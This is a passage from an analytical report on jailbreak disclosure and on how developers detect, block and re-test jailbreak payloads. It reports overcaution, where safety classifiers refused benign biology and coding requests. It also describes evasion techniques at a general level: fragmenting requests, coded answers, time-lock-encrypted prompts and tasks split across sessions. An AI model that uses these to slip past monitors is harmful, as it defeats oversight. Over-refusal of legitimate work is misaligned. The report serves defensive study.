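It is often unclear whether these promises cover jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to pursue people who follow its disclosure policy when researching vulnerabilities, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, even though it also invites people to email in jailbreaks. Suing someone who accepted that invitation would embarrass Anthropic, but the text doesn't clearly rule it out. OpenAI's terms were more explicit in July 2024. Its safe harbour covered research into model issues if the research followed its policy, though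 those terms may have changed since.

0DIN's terms contain no safe harbour, and Mozilla couldn't waive another company's rights. Mozilla does offer a strong safe harbour for its own products. A 2024 version of its *Security Bug Bounty Program* treats research that follows the program's rules as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and waives any conflicting terms of service.

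That wording matters because the Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone doesn't exceed authorised access merely by using permitted access for an improper purpose. This helps a researcher who tries a jailbreak through their own account. But the case didn't involve AI models, and the Court left open whether a contract or policy can put part of a system off limits, so it is uncertain whether a court would treat a model's refusal as a limit on access under the Act.

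Sharing a payload could be an offence in the UK. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an article while intending it to be used in offences such as unauthorised access, or believing that such use is likely. An "article" includes data in electronic form, so a payload saved as text could qualify.

It is less clear how the section applies to jailbreaks. A payload that gets a model to write malware might assist a hacking offence, although the user would still have to get the malware and use it. A payload that only produces biological instructions would probably fall outside the section, unless jailbreaking the model was itself unauthorised access. The finder's beliefs also matter. Someone who sends a payload to the developer's security team can easily explain why they didn't expect a crime, but someone who posts it on a public forum may find this harder. Microsoft's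 case against the Storm-2139 group, covered later in this report, also involved stolen customer credentials, so it is a poor guide to how courts would treat a researcher using their own account.

### Proposals for a better system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make now:

- Confidentiality agreements should protect full prompts and harmful answers, but let finders publish a general account after a fix or a fixed period. They should also let finders warn governments and other affected developers.
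- Developers should publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting routes should stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and fixes with each other, and publish how much they use the Forum's agreement.

The first change looks practical, since Anthropic already runs its Fable 5 cyber programme without a confidentiality agreement.

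In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. A finder would submit a payload once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. It would then help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models. Part of this may already be under way. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports on AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

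A clearinghouse would have saved Barton-Cooper much of his year of emails, and it could warn developers outside the Forum. But it would also hold a large collection of working payloads, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Notifying every developer at once would send the payload to companies with weak security, so the clearinghouse might have to send some of them only a summary at first.

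It also couldn't make a developer fix anything. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports doesn't create the capacity to act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record that it knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Published repair times would at least show customers and regulators which developers had left a known jailbreak unfixed.

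## Telling a payload from ordinary input

After receiving a payload, a developer has to find out who else is using it. The developer also has to catch payloads that nobody has reported. Both tasks require searching millions of ordinary messages for a few that may look much like the rest.

### Why appearance is a poor guide

People paste texts as long as the Freedom Seed into chatbots for ordinary reasons, such as to get a summary of an interview or continue a conversation they began with another company's model. Other supposed signs of a jailbreak are also unreliable. Novelists ask for criminal characters who talk convincingly about their work, language students tell the model to play a waiter, programmers send text full of tags and numbered rules, and administrators who find malware on a server ask how it works.

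Looking for several signs at once helps less than one might expect, because an ordinary request can show most of them together. For example, a screenwriter might paste in a formatted script, ask the model to play a hacker and ask for technically accurate dialogue.

Even a plain request can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A chemist's questions about that work could look much like a poisoner's. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

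### Recognising a known text

Recognising a particular payload is much easier than judging an unfamiliar text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the first task syntactic censorship, which checks whether a text contains a given pattern, and the second semantic censorship, which judges what the text means.

The simplest syntactic filter computes a short fingerprint of each message and compares it with the fingerprints of known payloads. This is fast and cheap, but with the usual kind of fingerprint, changing a single comma is enough to avoid a match. A more forgiving filter cuts both texts into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counts how many they share. If someone changes each word with probability *q*, independently of the others, the expected share of runs that survive is

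(1 − *q*)⁵

With 5% of the words changed, 77% of the runs remain, which is still an unmistakable match for a long text. With 20% changed, 33% remain. A complete paraphrase or a translation leaves almost none, and another AI model can produce either in seconds. Rewording is a risk for the attacker, though, because the new version may not work as well and somebody has to test it again.

Mass sharing makes a payload easier for the developer to detect. When a payload spreads through a forum, many unrelated accounts may send nearly the same long text within a few days. The developer can search for this pattern without having seen the payload before, but the pattern won't appear if one person keeps the payload private.

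Harmless texts also repeat. Thousands of people use the same popular prompt templates, and an app may send identical standing instructions with every request. Repetition therefore justifies examining a text but not blocking it. Even an exact match with a known payload doesn't reveal what the user wants, since a journalist might paste in the Freedom Seed to ask how it works.

### Reading the input and the output

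Developers mostly rely on trained classifiers to judge texts that nobody has seen before. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early Anthropic system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Both learned from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permitted explanations of high-school chemistry but forbade content on purifying restricted chemicals.

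A model without safety training wrote example questions and answers for each rule. Anthropic then had software paraphrase the examples, translate them and combine them with known jailbreaks. This variety helps against payloads because, unlike a fingerprint, a classifier trained on many wordings of a request may recognise a new one.

An input classifier can stop an attack before the model writes anything, but it has to predict how the model will respond, whereas an output classifier reads the response itself. Anthropic's output classifier estimated after every token how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading immediately, though they might see part of a harmful answer before it stopped. During testing, an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the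 classifier had flagged an answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The prototype also refused a great many legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The paper's abstract reports both the 3,000 hours of attacks and the small increase in refusals, but these results come from different systems.

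### Reading both together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it in pieces through harmless material. They could also have the model answer in coded language that a classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question. These tricks tended to make the answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two suggests that a better attack could lower accuracy by less.

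The team's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer alongside the question as the model writes. It took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. To reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier in front, which screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the larger one for a final decision. Because a false alarm from the smaller classifier only led to a second check, the team could set it to flag traffic more readily.

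### Reading the model's internal activity

The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the internal values, *ψ*, that the protected model computes anyway for each token. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*W*ᵀ*ψ* + *b*)

*W* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token on a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

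A naive probe can raise false alarms in two ways. It may flag an innocent text because of one odd token, so the team trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. It may also learn to flag harmless openings, because the training labels apply to whole conversations and many harmful conversations begin innocently. The team therefore gave more weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, which let it give innocent openings a low score.

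In the finished system the probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The final score combines the two:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

Combining the probe with the classifier works better than using either alone, probably because they make different mistakes. Their scores on known jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. But only someone who runs the model can read the internal values the probe needs, each new model needs a new probe, and the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did.

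Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs, counting an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Added computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
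| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The finished system adds about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier did. Its refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the system scored in the background. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for much less of the improvement than that comparison suggests.

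The evidence that the finished system protects better is also weaker than it looks. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it were only as strong as the two classifiers in sequence, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Even against the oldest design, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates assume that attempts are independent.

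Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the finished system, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions at half the normal detail. Elsewhere in the paper they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and the vulnerability they found got answers to at least six of the eight. Experts from outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks of the two-classifier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The 1,736 hours are therefore better evidence of what bounty hunters can do than of what a well-equipped team could do.

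### Watching accounts over time

All of these detectors classify one conversation at a time. An attacker can spread a task over several sessions, each harmless on its own, or send the same payload from a dozen accounts. The developer has to keep some record of the sessions to connect them.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including those of business customers who could previously opt out of storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, so checking each session and then discarding it isn't enough. The company also wants to catch people who use stolen customer credentials, since each of their requests may look normal for that customer.

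Banks and hospitals may be unable to accept this, because their prompts contain material that only certain people may see. Under the new arrangement, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's software analyses them there and sends any alerts to the customer's staff, without review by Anthropic employees. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it works less well if the people who receive the alerts are the ones misusing the model.

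Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the 30-day rule also applied to Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Some eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without storage, but the real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

OpenAI is trying to avoid storing readable records. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* describes a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without giving staff access to the content. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. However, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

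The main differences between the methods are as follows:

| What the detector reads | Cost | Delay | Privacy burden | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One classifier run per message | Can act before the answer starts | Software reads the prompt | Requests that look harmless until the model puts them together |
| Output | A classifier runs throughout the answer | Acts partway through the answer | Software reads the answer | Coded answers |
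| Both together | Highest of the classifiers Anthropic compared | Acts before or during the answer | Software reads the whole exchange | Tasks split between sessions |
| Internal activity | Almost nothing per token | Acts during the answer | No extra copy of the text | Tasks split between sessions, and models the defender doesn't run |
| Account behaviour | Storage and repeated analysis | Hours or days, often after the harm | Someone keeps records of many innocent users | New accounts, and attackers who use several services |

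### Fable 5's categories and safety margin

A classifier also needs a rule about what to block, and for cybersecurity that rule is hard to write. Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good users |
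| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Professional security testers do much of the work in the second category every day. Their requests differ from a criminal's in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the prompt doesn't reliably show either. The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws is also hard to draw, because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, and nobody may know that until someone has found it.

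Because of these uncertainties, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its earlier models, so it blocks more requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin makes jailbreaks less useful, since a payload that makes a request look slightly safer may only unlock something harmless. To unlock a dangerous request, the payload has to make it look much safer to the classifier.

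According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier fired at launch, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence about techniques defenders have had time to study, but much weaker evidence about new ones. In an internal Anthropic test, the classifiers stopped all progress on offensive tasks, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that nobody in that test tried to evade them.

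After the June dispute over Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also produces more false positives on routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign.

A better description of what to block can reduce this trade-off. Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked almost everything related to biology. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it has not published how many more it misses than the first one did.

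### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if payloads are rare. Suppose that 10 million sessions include 100 payloads, and that a detector catches 95% of payloads and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions. It finds 95 payloads. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 sessions, which is about 10,000. The share of alerts that are correct is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

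These numbers are invented, but the false-positive rate is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues' finished system refused 0.05% of real traffic, though they counted queries, not sessions.

Catching all 100 payloads would barely help, since 99% of the alerts would still be false. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, but about 91% of the alerts would still be false. At five minutes per alert, a person would need over 800 hours to review the original alerts.

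A second check removes nearly all the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same accuracy and looks only at sessions that the first detector flagged. It confirms about 90 of the 95 payloads and wrongly confirms about 10 of the 10,000 legitimate sessions. That leaves about 100 alerts, which a person could review in a day, and about 90% of them are correct. However, the two checks together miss about 10 payloads, while the first alone missed five.

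Real checks are rarely independent. A penetration tester's question about exploits is likely to trigger any classifier trained to flag exploits. If the second check wrongly confirms 20% of the first one's false alarms, 2,000 legitimate sessions remain flagged and only about 4% of the alerts are correct. Encouragingly, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it shows that one may catch attacks the other misses, but it doesn't show that the two wrongly flag different legitimate sessions.

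A check that uses a different kind of information is more likely to be independent. For example, the developer can compare the flagged sessions with each other. False alarms mostly come from people who wrote different things for different reasons, while 95 copies of one payload would form a clear cluster. However, the 95% in the example is an average over many payloads. A detector that misses one copy of a text will probably miss the others, so if all 100 sessions used the same payload, it might well catch nearly all of them or almost none.

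How accurate an alert needs to be depends on what the developer does with it. A false alarm that sends a question to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but one that closes a hospital's account could do real damage.

### What the impossibility results prove

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter, however it is trained, can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

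Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and chooses a starting number *r*. The solution is

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to square *r* over and over, *t* times in a row, and cryptographers believe there is no shortcut. The setter can use *p* and *q* to reduce the huge exponent first, and finishes almost at once.

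In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that it can be read only after solving the puzzle. Encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random numbers a language model uses to choose words, and generate a prompt that looks ordinary. The target model reverses the process, solves the puzzle, reads the request and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

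The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal activity. Most importantly, it assumes a model built to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions inside them. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but reply that attacks which once seemed contrived have later caused real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter is unbreakable, but it isn't evidence that today's filters fail often.

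The attacker in the proof generates a new prompt each time, unlike people who share a payload. If thousands of people pasted the same prompt, the filter could match the text without solving anything. The theorem also doesn't cover a probe like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' system, because it reads the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety, which leaves room for defences inside it.

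A second theorem covers filters that read the model's output, including some filters more powerful than the model. The proof uses a definition of harm under which neither the model nor the filter can work out which outputs are harmful. That definition might fit a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later, but it doesn't fit a recipe for a nerve agent, which an expert can recognise.

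Glukhov and colleagues' earlier arguments concern judging meaning, and one relies on Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will do some particular thing, such as behave like a virus, so a filter that checks code can't always be right. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A practical filter can also block code it can't classify, though this produces more false positives.

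Glukhov and colleagues also argue that if a user and a model can share any reversible code, every output might be a harmful text in disguise, even a pancake recipe. A filter that sees only the output must then allow everything or block everything. The argument assumes that the model can apply the code without mistakes, which GPT-4 often couldn't do in 2023. That assumption has become more realistic as models have improved. But the user normally has to tell the model which code to use, and an exchange classifier reads that instruction along with the answer. They accept that their strict result doesn't apply to a filter that sees both.

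Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that no single-session filter can reliably stop. The attacker asks for the harmless parts of a malicious program in separate sessions and assembles them afterwards. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring can connect the parts if they all come from one account, but not if the attacker gets them from different companies' models. The attacker must know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, so the attack offers little to a novice who wants a finished text to paste in.

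## Blocking a payload and checking that the block holds

A developer that has confirmed a payload can usually block the exact text within hours. Blocking rewritten versions tends to take days, and a weakness that needs a new kind of defence can take months to fix. A sensible response therefore starts with crude measures and replaces them as better ones become ready.

### From the first report to the final fix

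| Step | Within hours | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Save the payload, the full exchange, the settings and the logs | Getting records that a partner or customer holds |
| Confirm affected versions | Run the payload a few times on every model and product on a current list | Measuring a success rate for each one |
| Limit active abuse | Match the known text, suspend accounts, send suspect requests to a weaker model | Separating attackers from researchers and the curious |
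| Update classifiers | Train and evaluate a new version | Releasing it on every service |
| Search past traffic | Run an automated search of stored sessions | Human review of the matches |
| Retrain the model, if needed | Collect examples | Training, then repeating the safety and quality tests |
| Test again | Run the original payload and a library of known attacks | Letting skilled people attack the new system |

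Collecting evidence comes first because the later steps can destroy it. Once a developer has replaced a classifier, nobody can run the payload against the old system unless the team kept a copy of that system. Stored conversations also expire. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company deletes business customers' prompts and answers after 30 days, unless its automated systems flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. If a payload circulates for six weeks before anyone reports it, the company will have deleted the first twelve days of unflagged traffic.

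The team needs an up-to-date list of everything the developer sells to confirm which versions are affected. Without one, it may fix only the product named in the report. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic commits to keeping such a list and to checking that its safeguards perform consistently across products.

The next step is to limit the damage while a better fix is under way. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But a developer can block the exact text of a payload without waiting for a severity rating, since few legitimate users will ever send it.

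Computing time is a small part of the delay in updating a classifier. In 2025 Anthropic could train a new version in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but releasing it sometimes took days more. The company expected such updates to take one to ten days in many cases. Fixing a more basic weakness could require new techniques or design changes, which would take weeks to months.

A search of past traffic shows who else used the payload and what they got from it. It can also reveal someone testing small variations of the payload that look unremarkable on their own. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the records stay in those companies' clouds.

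Anthropic doesn't keep records for every customer, so other people may have used the payload even if the search finds none.

Retraining the model is the slowest step, although some researchers want to automate it. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a system that pairs each jailbreak it detects with a refusal and trains the model on these pairs while the model is in use. It mixes in ordinary questions so the model doesn't learn to refuse too much. A large developer would probably hesitate to change a model for all its users based on an automatic detector's results, since attackers could send the detector misleading examples.

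### Blocking a text and blocking its family

A filter that recognises the wording of the Freedom Seed stops people who paste it, but does little against someone who understands why the text works and writes another that persuades the model in the same way. To stop both, the developer has to block the whole family of texts that rely on the same strategy.

Building a new universal jailbreak from scratch can be slow. In Anthropic's public challenge against an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. A developer that can release a new classifier within a few days can roughly keep up with attackers who work at that speed.

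An attacker can use a blocked payload as the starting point for a new one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by government testers, that improved a less effective jailbreak step by step until it was an effective universal one. If a block only weakens a family of attacks, a system like this could start from the versions that remain.

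### The Rapid Response experiment

In November 2024, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples of it. They assumed that some jailbreaks would always get through, while developers at the time were still looking mainly for defences that would hold against every attack.

The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies against three models, each with a separate filter that checked the user's input. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful attack. Another language model summarised how the example worked and wrote variants for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. The researchers call this "jailbreak proliferation". They used the variants and ordinary user messages to build five kinds of defence.

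The best defence retrained the input filter on this material. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It also cut the success rate of altered versions of each strategy that the defender had never seen, such as a many-shot attack with more examples, by 93.6%.

A simpler defence used text-matching rules written by a language model. It also cut attacks of the familiar kind more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. When the retrained filter trained on the full set of generated variants, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time across both test sets, compared with 12% when it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples.

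Peng and colleagues found that the retrained filter refused only slightly more ordinary messages than before. However, those messages came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that other researchers had already cleared of inappropriate content. Few would have resembled an attack, so the test gives little indication of how often the filter would refuse legitimate requests from novelists, security staff or biologists. The filter had also been trained on messages from the same collection, which probably helped it classify the test messages as harmless.

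The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so none was designed to get around the new filter. The team acknowledges that a real attacker might study the filter and design one that does.

### Later evidence from practice

Anthropic adopted the method for its own models. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the method as an important reason to believe the company can fix jailbreaks quickly, and sets a target of days to weeks, depending on the threat.

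To test it, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking an earlier system, and divided them by date. A new classifier trained on variants of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. This test is closer to a developer's situation than the 2024 experiment, because people kept inventing attacks after the training data ended. However, the testers were still attacking the old system, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in the new one.

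The increase in wrongful refusals was also easier to see. On a set of harmless but advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so the update blocked about one more question in every 28. Anthropic expected that adding more examples of harmless biology to the training data would reduce the false positives.

Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for biological and similar weapons would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It doesn't appear to have published a record that would let outsiders check this. Gaps in protection of a day or two would be tolerable if, as Anthropic assumes, an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. They would matter much more if one answer were enough, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone in that case.

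A block can also become less effective over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one month of labelled data became less accurate over the next nine months, as attackers moved on to new methods. Paying people to label new examples every week would be expensive, so the detector learned from its own labels instead. This worked because attacks changed slowly enough for regular retraining to keep up. It might work less well after a sudden change, when the detector's own labels are least reliable.

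### What changed when Fable 5 came back

Anthropic had about two and a half weeks between the suspension of Fable 5 and the end of the export controls to review the evidence and train its new classifier. If training took as little time as in 2025, most of those weeks went to other work, such as agreeing on what needed to change.

Anthropic reports that this classifier blocks "the specific technique" in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. It says that in the few cases where the model still gives some information, it is too little to help an attacker. The company doesn't give the number of attempts, say how much they differed, or report a separate result for reworded versions. Even with the government's general tests of the safeguards, the public evidence supports a claim about this one technique but gives outsiders much less information about related ones.

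The main loss was in ordinary programming, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flagged. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news summary, says users complained within days that coding was more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions. The biology complaints probably had little to do with Amazon's finding, because the broad biology classifier dated from the first launch in June. Anthropic took several weeks to narrow it, and professional biology research remained blocked.

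Some of the lost cyber work became possible again in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the company's coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same thing. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them.

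Under the September policy, Fable 5.1 would probably do the security review that Fable 5 refused to do for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic spent part of June closing a way around a restriction that it largely lifted within three months. Penetration testing and the exploit demonstration in the same report would still be off limits. Anthropic says that testing of the newer safeguards, some of it by outside organisations, found no critical-severity jailbreak. That result doesn't show how many less severe ones the testers found.

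### An acceptance test for the fix

Before calling a payload fixed, a team should test the new system on five sets of prompts and decide in advance what counts as a pass for each:

| Test set | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|
| The original payload | The block doesn't work, or doesn't work on every product |
| Variants that nobody used in training | The classifier learned the wording and missed the strategy |
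| Unrelated harmful requests | The update weakened protection somewhere else |
| Benign lookalikes | Legitimate users are paying for the fix |
| Older payloads | The update reopened a weakness that an earlier one had closed |

The unseen variants should have a different author from the training variants. If the same language model wrote both sets, a good result may show only that the classifier has learned that model's writing patterns. At least some of the unseen variants should come from a person who knows how the new classifier works and is trying to beat it.

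Good lookalikes closely resemble the payload. Those for the Freedom Seed would include long pasted conversations, arguments about AI ethics and a journalist's request for a summary of the payload, while those for Amazon's technique would include many ordinary bug fixes. The team can also run the candidate classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month. Even a few hours may expose an obvious problem before customers notice it.

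To check that older payloads stay blocked, a developer needs a library of past attacks. Anthropic made about 10,000 test cases by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and a new version of its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. The new version also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks that bounty hunters had used against an early system, compared with 93.1% for the previous version.

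The test should cover the whole service, including what happens after a block. Requests that Fable 5's new classifier blocked went to Claude Opus 4.8, which could produce the same exploit demonstration. This fits the company's aim of protecting only the abilities that set Fable 5 apart. But if a payload works on several models, a fallback could send it to a second model that is also vulnerable.

### What zero successes in 300 attempts can show

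Suppose the team runs the payload 300 times after the fix and it never works. The true success rate might still be above zero. If it is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A success rate of 1% would therefore still be compatible with the test, and would give about ten successes in every 1,000 attempts. (The Wilson interval used earlier gives a limit of about 1.3%, mainly because it is two-sided.)

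If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. To bring it down to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Automated tests can easily run that many for a single message, but a long transcript with follow-up questions costs much more to run.

The number of different prompts matters as well. Running one payload with one harmful request 300 times gives a lot of information about that combination but almost none about variants. Running 30 variants ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent attempts either. If none of the 30 ever works, the upper bound on the share of variants that could work is about 10%.

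The same arithmetic applies to the lookalikes. If the new classifier wrongly blocks none of 300 lookalikes, its false-positive rate on them could still be 1%. At that rate, a service that receives a million lookalikes would block 10,000 by mistake.

### Where a central fix doesn't reach

A developer can update the systems it runs, and sometimes those its partners run. Anthropic says its classifiers work consistently when customers use its models through other companies' clouds, though monitoring and rapid response differ in some technical details. Customers with a legitimate need can get exemptions from certain classifiers, so a payload might still work through one of their accounts. Anthropic can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

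Developers can easily overlook older models, which businesses often keep using because they have built and tested their software around them. Several of Anthropic's older models could also produce the exploit demonstration, but the company's announcement describes the new classifier only for Fable 5. That was reasonable if the demonstration was as harmless as Anthropic argued. For a more dangerous payload, the developer would have to extend the block to its older models or stop selling those models, and either would disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong.

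Other developers' models need their own fixes. Anthropic's classifier did not stop anyone from using Kimi K2.7 to find the same vulnerabilities. Some developers also leave reported flaws unfixed.

Downloaded open-weight models are the hardest to protect. The developer can publish a filter with the current version, but people who have already downloaded the model can run it without one. A company that hosts the model for others could protect its own customers by training a filter as Peng and colleagues did, using their public code. The company would need at least one example of the attack, so someone has to be willing to send them the payload.

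## How attacks are packaged and distributed, and how much that adds to the danger

People began sharing jailbreak prompts soon after chatbots became popular. By 2024, thousands of people were swapping and discussing them in dedicated Reddit and Discord groups, and there were websites for the same purpose. The usual advice was to copy a prompt, paste it and see what happened. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, recalls that much of this material was unverified and often didn't work. Her employer, the security firm Bitsight, tracked the trade from July 2025 to July 2026 and found it on forums, in code repositories, in Telegram channels and in private messages. Some users had moved on from fixed prompts to methods that take more work.

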